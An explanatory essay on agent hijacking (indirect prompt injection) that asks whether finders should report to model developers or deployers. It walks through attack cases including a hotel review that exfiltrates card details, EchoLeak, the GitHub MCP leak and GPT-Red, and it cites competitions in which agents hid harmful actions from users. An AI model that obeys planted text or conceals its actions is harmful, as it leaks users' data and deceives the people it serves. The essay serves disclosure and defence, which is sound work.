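# Who should be notified and who must fix it when agent-hijacking content is found

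## Hijacking content and the parties it involves

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as browsing the web, sending email, running code or paying for a hotel room. To do these things, it has to read what other people have written. In agent hijacking, an attacker puts text, called hijacking content, in a web page, email, shared document or code comment. The text is worded so that an agent that reads it will follow the attacker instead of its user. Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection.

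Such an attack usually involves several organisations that meant no harm. The model developer trained the model. The deployer built or runs the agent, chose its tools and permissions, and offers it to users; sometimes it is also the model developer. The content owner controls the page, file or message that contains the hijacking text, and a host stores that content and can take it down. When a finder (whoever discovers the problem) looks for someone to tell, each of these parties can say with some justification that the fault lies elsewhere. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, consulted 49 experts, and concluded that flaw reporting for AI is decades behind flaw reporting for ordinary software.

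### How a hijack works

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone puts malicious instructions into data an agent may take in, and the agent then takes "unintended, harmful actions". The definition comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A hijacking begins when an agent, acting on a user's request, calls a tool that returns a page, file or message containing an attacker's instructions. The model receives this text in the same stream as the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute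 Paradigm* (2026) points out that in a common design, the model reads the new text and picks its next action in a single step, so the attacker's words are present when it chooses. If the model follows them, it requests a tool call, which the surrounding software carries out with whatever access the user has granted. The agent is often logged in as the user, so the attacker can act with the user's authority without stealing a password.

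Telling agents to ignore outside text would not help much. An agent that has to summarise reviews has to read reviews.

The victim may not notice the attack. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition in which an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Over three weeks, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded.

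Hijacking differs from jailbreaking, in which a user gets around a chatbot's restrictions. NIST distinguishes the two by what the attacker controls. A jailbreak is a kind of direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user and types to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls something the model will read and may never open the product. A deployer can suspend a jailbreaker's account, but the user of a hijacked agent has done nothing wrong and is often the person the attack hurts.

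In the earliest attacks, users typed the hostile prompt themselves. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, the company Preamble privately reported this direct form to OpenAI in May 2022, and the developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" that September. The following February, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, examined attacks in which someone other than the user supplies the prompt. They built mock applications on OpenAI's models and also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, whose sidebar could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions hidden in a page's source code got the chatbot to coax a user into revealing their real name. In another test, a mock email assistant forwarded the hostile text to contacts in its user's address book. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak,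 but followed similar text when it came from a page.

Greshake and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft. It is still not fully settled whether they had found a wholly new vulnerability. They conceded that this was a "grey area", since it was already well known that prompts could steer these models.

It is not always clear whether manipulative text counts as hijacking content. A fake review that praises a bad hotel may sway an agent as it sways a person. Villa and Tan (2026), in *Prismata*, a defence for browsing agents, leave such reviews to website moderators, who had the problem long before agents existed. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) uses a broader definition, under which text planted in an apartment listing counts as an injection if it wins the listing an undeserved recommendation, even though no data leaks.

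### A review on a hotel's page

In a hypothetical case, a booking company offers an AI travel agent that runs on another firm's model. A traveller gives the agent her card details and asks it to find and book a quiet hotel in Porto for three nights. Using a browsing tool supplied by a third firm, the agent opens a small hotel's page and reads the reviews to find out what past guests say about noise. One review, written by a stranger, complains about the parking and also contains instructions, hidden from human readers, for any AI that reads it. The agent follows them and sends the card details and travel dates to an outside address. It also books the room and tells the traveller that everything went through.

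Published examples come close to this. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test of hijacking, has 629 trials that each pair a user's task with an attacker's task. One of its four settings is a travel agency. In a travel trial that *AgentSentry* (2026) reproduces, the user wants the best-rated hotels in Paris and London within a daily budget of $500. The hostile text is in the same review records as the ratings, so the agent has to read it to do the task. The attacker only wanted the agent to promote a particular hotel. Villa and Tan describe a more damaging version, in which a stranger's product review gets a shopper's agent to post her credit card details in a reply. They call this cross-site prompting, after cross-site scripting, an old attack in which a stranger's code runs on a legitimate website. Websites now remove code from what visitors submit, but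 this doesn't catch a hostile review because the review is written in ordinary language.

Seven parties have some part in the hotel case. What each can see and change depends on contracts and settings, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker (the stranger) | The review, and any data that arrives | The wording; can post it again elsewhere |
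| Hotel (content owner) | The review and perhaps the account behind it | Can delete the review or screen new ones |
| Website host | The stored page, visitor logs, other sites it stores | Can remove the page or search other sites for the same text |
| Maker of the browsing tool | How the tool turns a page into text; seldom a particular booking | Whether undisplayed text reaches the model |
| Booking company (deployer) | The request, the page text and every tool call | Tools, permissions, confirmation steps, choice of model |
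| Model developer | Text that passes through its service; nothing if the deployer runs its own copy | The model's training, and filters around it |
| Traveller | Her request and the agent's reply | What she lets the agent use; can cancel her card |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* describes agent security as a shared responsibility and adds that each actor has different access to, and control over, the parts of the system. The hotel case shows why sharing it is awkward. The booking company can see the review enter the agent and the card details leave it, but it can't delete the review or retrain the model. The model developer may see both too, if the text passes through its service, but it doesn't set the agent's permissions. The hotel could delete the review quickly, but it has no way of knowing that an agent obeyed it.

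In real cases, one party can have more than one role. OpenAI makes both a model and a browsing agent, so it fills two of the rows. A content owner, such as the hotel, can also plant the hijacking text itself.

### Coordinated disclosure and what it assumes

Software security has a settled routine for handling newly found flaws, called coordinated disclosure. The finder first privately tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public after a fix or on an agreed date. *Understanding CVD*, a guide from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the steps. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor, the organisation that created or maintains the product. The vendor checks the report, ranks it against others, and then develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch. Users learn from a public notice, called an advisory, which products have the flaw and what to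 do, and the organisations that run the product install the patch. If several vendors share a flaw, a neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC can pass the report to all of them and set a common date.

In vulnerability disclosure, an embargo is the period when those who know about a finding keep it private. A disclosure deadline is the date on which the finder publishes whether or not a fix exists. A CVE record is a public, numbered entry for one vulnerability, which security scanners and administrators use to track it. Numbering authorities (CNAs), often the makers of the affected products, issue the numbers. A bug bounty pays finders for reports within a stated scope, and OpenAI's covers prompt injection when the finder shows a realistic path to exposing user data. According to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*,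 the two US security agencies want companies to publish a disclosure policy, state their embargo periods and work out which reports need a CVE number.

All of this assumes that a flaw has an owner. In the hotel case, CERT/CC's description of a vendor fits the model developer, the booking company and the maker of the browsing tool about equally well. It does not fit the hotel, whose page has no defect in the usual sense. NIST observes that different organisations often handle training, deployment and application building, and that one model's weaknesses can reach many applications. A weakness may also affect more than one model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, an analysis of the Gray Swan contest, reports that each of the 13 leading models tested was successfully attacked at least once, and that some families of attack worked on several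 models. Longpre and colleagues found that companies receiving reports of AI flaws do not pass them on by default, so the finder has to notify each party separately.

A vendor also expects to reproduce what a finder reports, but the same hijacking input can give different results each time it is run. CAISI tried five kinds of hijack on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model from 2024. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% when CAISI allowed 25. If every attack had had an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would have raised the rate to nearly 100%, so some combinations of attack and task presumably failed every time while others succeeded at random. An attack that works one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time, and a vendor that stops testing there will dismiss a true report as false. The effect can also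 depend on the surrounding code. Greshake and colleagues used hidden comments to influence a coding assistant in small examples, but the effect was much weaker in larger programs.

The last assumption is that a patch can fix the flaw, meaning remove it. Ordinary software has a version with the flaw and a later one without it, and an administrator can tell which is installed. Most of what a model developer can offer against hijacking is mitigation, which makes attacks rarer or less harmful but leaves the flaw in place. The Claude model that CAISI tested resisted known attacks far better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then wrote new attacks for that model and succeeded 81% of the time. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security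 project OWASP, still called the problem unsolved because no reliable mechanism enforces different privileges for different parts of a model's input.

The parts around the model are still ordinary software, and the usual routine for fixing software flaws can work for them. If a browsing tool passes on text that the page never displays, its maker can fix that in a new version. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that let an attacker extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single crafted email, has a CVE record like other software vulnerabilities.

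### The text and the weakness

A finder may have discovered either hijacking content or a weakness in an agent. Someone who opens the source of the hotel's page and sees a concealed passage addressed to AI systems has found hijacking content, but may not know whether any agent obeys it. A researcher who puts a harmless test instruction on a private page and watches the booking agent follow it has found a weakness, and there is no hostile page to take down. Greshake and colleagues also found weaknesses. They worked with mock applications and local files, and put nothing in public places where other people's chatbots might retrieve it.

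The usual vocabulary does not separate these well. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation, which fits the leak of the traveller's card. They define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in identical words, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, so either term could describe the review or the agent's readiness to obey it.

Yet the review and the agent need separate fixes. Deleting the review won't stop the agent from obeying the next one, and repairing the booking company's agent leaves the review live for every other company's agent that reads the page. The hotel needs only the page's address and a copy of the passage. The model developer needs the model's version and the product through which the finder reached it. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms ask for little more than the model's name. The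 number of attempts the finder made, and how many worked, would also help. Timing differs too, because at least one attacker already knows a trick found on a live page, whereas a researcher may demonstrate one in a laboratory before any attacker knows it.

Either kind of finding raises the questions of whom the finder should tell and who must fix the problem, and these can be different people. Somebody has to warn the traveller because she can cancel her card, but she can't fix the agent or remove the hijacking content from the page.

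## The view that the model developer should be told and should fix it

On 3 May 2022 Jon Cefalu of Preamble, an AI safety start-up, emailed the model developer OpenAI what was probably the first report of prompt injection. He reported that text inserted into the input of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI then offered to other companies, could divert it from the task a customer had set. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and ideas for reducing the risk on 19 May, but its timeline has no entry for a fix.

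The finding stayed private until September, when Preamble published an academic paper and Riley Goodside posted an example on Twitter. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, Selvi (2022) dates the public release to Goodside's tweet. Days after the paper appeared, Twitter users hijacked a GPT-3 bot run by the job-listing site Remoteli.io. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, hundreds of people tried the trick and the bot shut down. On 22 September Preamble made its May report public. Cefalu wrote in a comment on the security blog Schneier on Security (2022) that it did so because the issue was widely covered in the news and attackers were already using it.

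Preamble followed coordinated disclosure by telling the one company that could change the model and then waiting for months. But Remoteli.io had to deal with the attack, and Preamble's timeline lists no warning to businesses like it.

Supporters of this view argue that whoever finds hijacking content should report it to the model developer, who should fix the problem. They reason that a hijack works because the model cannot reliably distinguish data from commands, so the cause lies in the model and every product built on it has the same weakness. They add that only the developer can retrain the model, and that one repair would protect every company that builds on it, which could be thousands for a popular model.

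### Data and commands

The claim about the cause has the firmest support. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with an older flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web page field meant for something harmless, such as a surname, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never treats that text as a command.

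A language model has no equivalent, because it receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In David C's example, a recruiter's software asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model processes both the recruiter's request and the candidate's sentence as text to continue from. Developers can train a model to prioritize real instructions, or mark which passages are data. David C argues that these methods add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks.

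This does not fully settle who should act. The booking company in the hotel example chose to give a traveller's card details to a vulnerable model, even though it did not create the weakness.

### Do attacks carry over?

If the weakness is in the model, an attack that works in one setting should often work in others. The Gray Swan competition provides the best test of this so far. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's 41 scenarios, designed with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Eighteen involved agents that call tools, 15 involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operate a computer with mouse and keyboard. Each scenario had a harmless user request, a place where an attacker could plausibly write, and a harmful action to trigger. In one, a user asks for a summary of urgent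 emails, and text in a marketing message gets the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

In most scenarios, a program checked for the harmful action and an AI judge scored the concealment. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers seldom do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The overall rate was about 3%, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models.

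To measure how well attacks transfer between models, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks transferred well from strong models to weak ones but poorly in the other direction. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. The organisers also found 63 almost identical attacks, built on one template, that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An earlier competition also found high transfer rates, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) takes as a sign of shared vulnerabilities. The paper warns of correlated failures, in which the same attack works on different AI systems.

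This supports the idea of a common weakness, but it also suggests that telling one developer may not be enough. An attack that beats the most resistant model probably also works on competitors' models, and reporting it to one company doesn't protect the other companies' customers. The organisers gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. They gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. An individual finder has no such arrangement, which is one reason for proposals for a shared reporting centre.

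Attacks are less certain to transfer between products than between models. In the competition, the techniques that worked best on coding agents were mostly different from those that worked best on agents using tools or screens. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a screen and 8.9% when it called tools. SuperAlign quotes a larger difference from Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. With extra safeguards switched off, 200 attempts never succeeded against a tightly limited coding agent, while 200 attempts against an agent operating a screen succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Both agents used the same model and so had the same underlying weakness, but only the one operating a screen was easy to exploit.

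An attacker can partly overcome the differences between products by practising on a copy of the target. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an AI model, GPT-Red, that OpenAI trained to attack other models. OpenAI gave the model a description of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, made by Andon Labs, and a simulated copy to practise on. The attacks it developed worked on the real machine. They cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities, and tests of new safeguards were under way by July 2026.

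### What a developer can do

The argument that only the developer can make the repair is nearly right, but a company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can train that copy further. Few such companies could afford to do what OpenAI did with GPT-Red, an attacker model that it trained alongside a group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them while still finishing their tasks. It then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. One class of direct attack had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the model released with this training. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability.

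Training also seems to matter more than capability. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found only a weak correlation that could have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but 8.5% of attacks on Gemini succeeded, compared with 4.8% of attacks on Kimi.

Developers now publish figures on how well many of their releases resist hijacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an automated test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI put GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna into ChatGPT in October. Wallstreetcn's *GPT-6 Shows Stronger Resistance to Jailbreak Attacks* (Bao Yilong, 2026) cites OpenAI's system card for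 their resistance rates, which were 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna. Luna, which serves free users, therefore had a failure rate of 4.20%, compared with 2.94% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). If the two tests are comparable, which they may not be, the free model became slightly easier to hijack.

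These scores depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from August, reports a perfect score for a version of GPT-5.6 Sol against known attacks that arrive through connected apps. OpenAI has since dropped that test as too easy. The newer test has a different limitation because OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks both to train its models and to measure them.

An outside test is more informative. Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions on both models. It estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a given scenario was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled, so training may not explain all of the improvement. ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by a German IT firm, compares Astra's 8.5% with 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 but doesn't mention the 15 attempts, so both numbers are hard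 to interpret.

The attacks in that set were also old, and a new model tends to look best against old attacks. New attacks can succeed far more often. In CAISI's test of Claude, they raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. In a replica of the Gray Swan competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants.

Even a good fix takes time to reach everyone who uses the model. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August 2026, ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's coding agent Codex stayed on the July version. Outside companies may stay on an old version for much longer if they have built and tested a product around it. With open-weight models, the developer can publish a better version but can't replace the copies people have already downloaded.

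### Fifty versions of the review

Suppose the stranger in the hotel example posts 50 variants of the hostile review where travel agents will read them. Suppose also that each has a 3% chance of success, about the average in the competition, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that all 50 fail is 0.97^50, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 78%.

On these assumptions, the developer seems to be the right party to notify. Deleting one of the 50 reviews lowers the chance of a hijack by less than one percentage point. Retraining would lower it from 78% to about 10% if it cut the success rate of each attempt to 0.21%, Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's test.

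The attempts are probably not independent, though. Variants of one text resemble each other, so a model that resists the first will probably resist many of the rest. The 3% is also an average over models and scenarios that differ greatly. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 0.5% of the time, and broke 13 of the 37 main scenarios at least once. If they had spread those attempts evenly over the scenarios, with the same chance of success each time, they would have broken about 30. Results for Anthropic's screen-operating agent show the same pattern. Single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, independent attempts would have reached a 78.6% chance of at least one success by the eighth try, but reaching it took 200 tries.

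However, an attacker who can watch the results will improve with practice, and participants in the competition could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on another. Results also vary from run to run, as they did in CAISI's tests. When the competition's organisers reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, many failed. For the Claude and GPT families, the rerun success rate was at least 50%, the reproducibility OpenAI asks for in bug bounty reports.

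The risk can be very different at the same 3% average success rate if attempts are not independent. For example, if one travel agent in ten falls for 30% of attempts and the other nine fall for none, the average is still 3%, but 50 variants aimed at a randomly chosen agent have about a 10% chance of at least one success. If that agent is one of the vulnerable ones, at least one variant is almost certain to succeed.

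Who can help most then depends on what those vulnerable agents have in common. If they all run the same version of a model, the developer can identify and retrain it, and one report could protect all of them. If they share a browsing tool that passes on text the page doesn't display, or can all send out card details without asking the traveller, the model developer can't correct the setting. A finder who has tested one product on one model usually can't tell which case applies.

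### The flaw remains after training

The main objection to this view is that developers may never be able to fix the problem completely. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. He suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can usually correct an ordinary program with this flaw, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for the technology.

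OpenAI has accepted much of this. In a December 2025 blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), the company compared prompt injection to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Dziemian and colleagues, whose transfer results are the best evidence for a common weakness, conclude that training the model isn't enough and call for defences in the surrounding system as well.

The developers' figures have improved a great deal since then, and the NCSC's assessment is consistent with training being useful. Willison, the developer who named prompt injection, describes on his weblog a challenge to extract a secret by emailing an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, which nobody managed in 6,000 attempts. The agent also had written rules for handling email, so the result may not be due to the model alone. Willison thinks the labs' training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises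 against using such agents where an attack could do irreversible damage. A failure rate of 0.21% would mean about two successful attacks for every thousand hostile texts, and a popular agent may read far more than that. Parameterised queries, used properly, have no comparable failure rate against SQL injection.

Defenders of the view can reply that a developer who can't fix a flaw may still have a duty to reduce the harm and warn people. A drug company that can't remove a side effect has to lower the risk where it can and warn doctors. By the same reasoning, a model developer that receives a good report should add the attack to its training, filter for it in the meantime and tell the companies that use the model. In May 2022 OpenAI probably couldn't have fixed the flaw in GPT-3, but it could have warned companies like Remoteli.io that strangers might take over a bot that read public tweets.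 Remoteli.io could then have decided whether to keep running its bot.

This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it changes the view it defends.

A warning is useful only if the companies that receive it act on it, for example by removing a tool or adding a confirmation step, so the developer is no longer the only party that has to act. The warning also has to be specific. A booking company can't learn whether its own agent is at risk from a system card's average over dozens of test scenarios, but it might from a finder's report on a particular model version and type of page. A developer can write to the customers who use its hosted service, but may not know who is running a downloaded copy.

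### Who hears about the hotel review

On this view, whoever finds the hostile review should report it to the developer of the travel agent's model. A finder who has only seen the page will lack most of the details the developer needs. The booking company may not disclose whose model it uses, and the finder may not know whether the company's agent has read the page. Since attacks that work on one model often work on others, a cautious finder would tell every major developer.

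The developer can then train against the attack and filter for similar text. If it accepts a duty to warn, it also tells the booking company, which can limit what the agent does with card details during the retraining. Nobody tells the hotel or its website host, so the review stays up. The traveller finds out only if the booking company discovers that her card details were taken and contacts her.

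## The view that the company running the agent should fix it

The booking company in the hotel example could have protected the traveller's card without changing the model. Its agent had to read reviews to find a quiet room, but it didn't need to have her card details while it read them, and it never needed to send those details to an address that a stranger supplied. Supporters of this view want people who find hijacking content to report it to the deployer, because the deployer decided what the agent could reach and can change it.

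Joseph Thacker argued for this view in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* in November 2025. Thacker earns bounties for finding flaws in AI products and used to treat prompt injection as a flaw that somebody could fix. He now thinks that about 95% of the time it is only a delivery mechanism, and that the vulnerability is what the application lets the model do afterwards. The 95% is his own estimate and isn't based on a count.

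His example is an application that lets people chat with their email. Anyone can send an email, so the application has to read text from strangers. Thacker describes three bugs that a hostile email could exploit:

- The application displays an image in the AI's answer, and the user's browser fetches it from the attacker's server, with a summary of the user's email in the image's address.
- The agent emails the summary to the attacker.
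- The agent opens a web page and passes on the summary in the page's address.

The hostile email is nearly the same each time, but the repairs differ. For the first bug, the application can load images only from trusted sites. For the second, it can ask the user before sending anything. For the third, it can open only addresses the user has supplied.

Thacker complains that companies often close such reports as duplicates because they all have "prompt injection" in the title. He has money at stake, since a duplicate usually earns the finder nothing. But a company that fixes only the image bug will still have an agent that emails secrets to strangers. He advises finders to name the harmful action in the title instead.

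Microsoft (2025) takes a similar position in describing its own defences. It calls prompt injection "not necessarily a vulnerability" and counts an injection as one only when it affects the user's security. It distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Training a model is a probabilistic defence. A rule in ordinary software that stops an agent from contacting unknown addresses can be deterministic, even if the agent's model is easy to manipulate.

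### What a deployer can change

Simon Willison (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that an agent can leak secrets when it combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The booking agent has all three, and removing any one would protect the card.

The company could start by limiting the agent's permissions. Microsoft advises organisations that build agents to grant only the privileges a task needs, and to withdraw them after each use. The booking agent could search for hotels without access to the card, then get permission to make one payment to the chosen hotel, up to an agreed price. Someone who hijacked the agent during the search would get only the travel dates. This works less well for an assistant whose only job is to answer questions about private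 email.

Preventing data from leaving is harder when an agent browses the web, because any request for a page can carry data in the address. The company could still make sure that card details go only to its payment service. That restriction would hold however many of the 50 hostile reviews in the earlier example succeeded. Some leaks are subtler. Microsoft points out that if an attacker can see whether an agent used a tool, the agent's choice can reveal one bit of information.

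The company can require a person to approve some of the actions that it can't rule out in advance. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft an email, but the user has to send it. If the booking agent had asked the traveller whether to send her card number to an unfamiliar address, she would probably have refused, but she might have approved a request that looked routine.

The most thorough repair is to separate the part of the agent that reads strangers' text from the part that can do damage. One component could read the reviews and return only a noise score from one to five, while another, with no access to the reviews, holds the payment card and makes the booking. Microsoft's research system FIDES takes a more general approach using information-flow control, a long-established technique that tracks where data came from and limits where it can go. Separation can make an agent less useful,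 because people often want one precisely to combine outside text with their own files.

A hostile review could still make the first component return a false score. Thacker accepts that some cases like this fall outside his argument. His example is an AI analyst that reads security logs and raises alerts. If text in a log makes it ignore a real intrusion, no permission setting will help, and having a person check every alert would defeat its purpose. He thinks prompt injection should probably count as a vulnerability there, and that the company can only improve its prompts, filters and training and accept the remaining risk.

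He puts such cases at about 5%, but the share must depend heavily on the product. A travel agent has to be able to recommend hotels, so if an attacker only wants it to promote a particular one, as in the AgentDojo trial, the deployer can't prevent the attack by removing a permission. The same is true of agents that screen job applicants or moderate comments. These products depend much more on the model's own resistance to hijacking, and therefore on the model's developer.

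### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw mentioned earlier, is a real-world test of the argument. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Itay Ravia (2025) describes the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, written for Aim Security, the start-up that found the flaw.

The email sat in the employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a subject the email seemed to cover. Copilot then retrieved the email, followed its instructions and put the most sensitive details it could find into the address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the details to the attacker without the employee having to click anything.

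Microsoft had anticipated attacks of this kind, but its safeguards failed. A classifier that looks for hostile instructions missed the email because the email read like a message to its human recipient. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers didn't recognise a less common way of writing them. A rule limited which sites the browser could load images from, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams address that would fetch outside pages on request. The link filter and the image rule are ordinary software, and a stricter version of either would probably have stopped the automatic leak.

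Aim reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was a very long time for a fix, and that the delay was partly due to the time it took to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the flaw to them. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the finished repair to May and the public advisory to 11 June. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers and reported that the flaw had affected no customers.

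Microsoft gave Goldman little detail about the repair, saying that it had "updated our products" and was adding further layers of defence. Reddy and Gujral, working from public information, write that Copilot reportedly now strips some kinds of links and images from outside content and lets organisations restrict its use of outside messages.

None of these accounts mentions retraining a language model. Ravia identifies the model behind Copilot as OpenAI's GPT-4, and the reported changes are all to the software around it. Microsoft may have retrained its classifier, which is a separate and much narrower model. As far as the public record shows, Microsoft, the deployer, fixed the vulnerability without help from OpenAI, the model developer, as one would expect from Thacker's argument.

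But fixing one flaw didn't protect Copilot from others. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product, in which a hostile email got Copilot to search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. A researcher found it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. In June 2026, a year after EchoLeak, The Next Web reported on SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs that could expose a Copilot user's email after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. In its advisory for SearchLeak, *CVE-2026-42824*, Microsoft told users that it had fully mitigated the problem and that they didn't need to do anything. Thacker warns that rewriting an agent's instructions after each attack becomes a game of "whack-a-mole". The same can happen when a company blocks the routes for leaking data one at a time.

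Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside content from internal data. They argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never used email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. But in their chart of defences, they mark this measure as failing against the final, automatic leak and rate strict limits on outgoing requests more highly. They didn't test either judgement experimentally.

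### The GitHub connector

In EchoLeak, one company had built the product and could fix it. In May 2025, the Swiss security company Invariant Labs published a case in which the user had assembled the agent from other companies' parts. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, offers a connector that lets an AI model read and change a user's projects. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools.

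Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user with one public project and several private ones. Anyone can file a bug report, called an issue, on a public project, and the attacker files one that contains hijacking text. When the user later asks the agent to look through the open issues, the agent reads the attacker's, opens the private projects and publishes information from them in the public project. In the demonstration, the agent revealed the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

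The researchers used Claude 4 Opus in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, but wrote that the attack would work on any agent using the connector, whatever its model. Newer models resist hijacking much better, so this particular text may no longer work on every agent. Each part did what its maker intended. The connector fetched what the agent asked for. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could see the private projects because it was working through the user's account. Invariant Labs concluded that the connector's code had no flaw, that the fault lay in the agent system as a whole, and that GitHub couldn't fix it alone.

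That left the users to act. Invariant Labs advised them to give agents access only to the projects the agents need, and published a rule that limits an agent to one project per session. The rule would have stopped this theft, but it also stops a programmer from asking an agent to compare two projects. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, so it had a commercial reason to favor this remedy.

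Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported that developers could avoid the problem by checking what they approve, though the researchers suspected that many choose "always allow". Neither source gives a figure.

In August 2025 GitHub (2025) described a new safeguard in the connector that scans tool calls involving public projects for passwords and similar secrets. GitHub presented the safeguard as a defence against prompt injection and made it free for everyone. The scanner could catch a leaked access key, but probably not private details such as a salary or a plan to emigrate.

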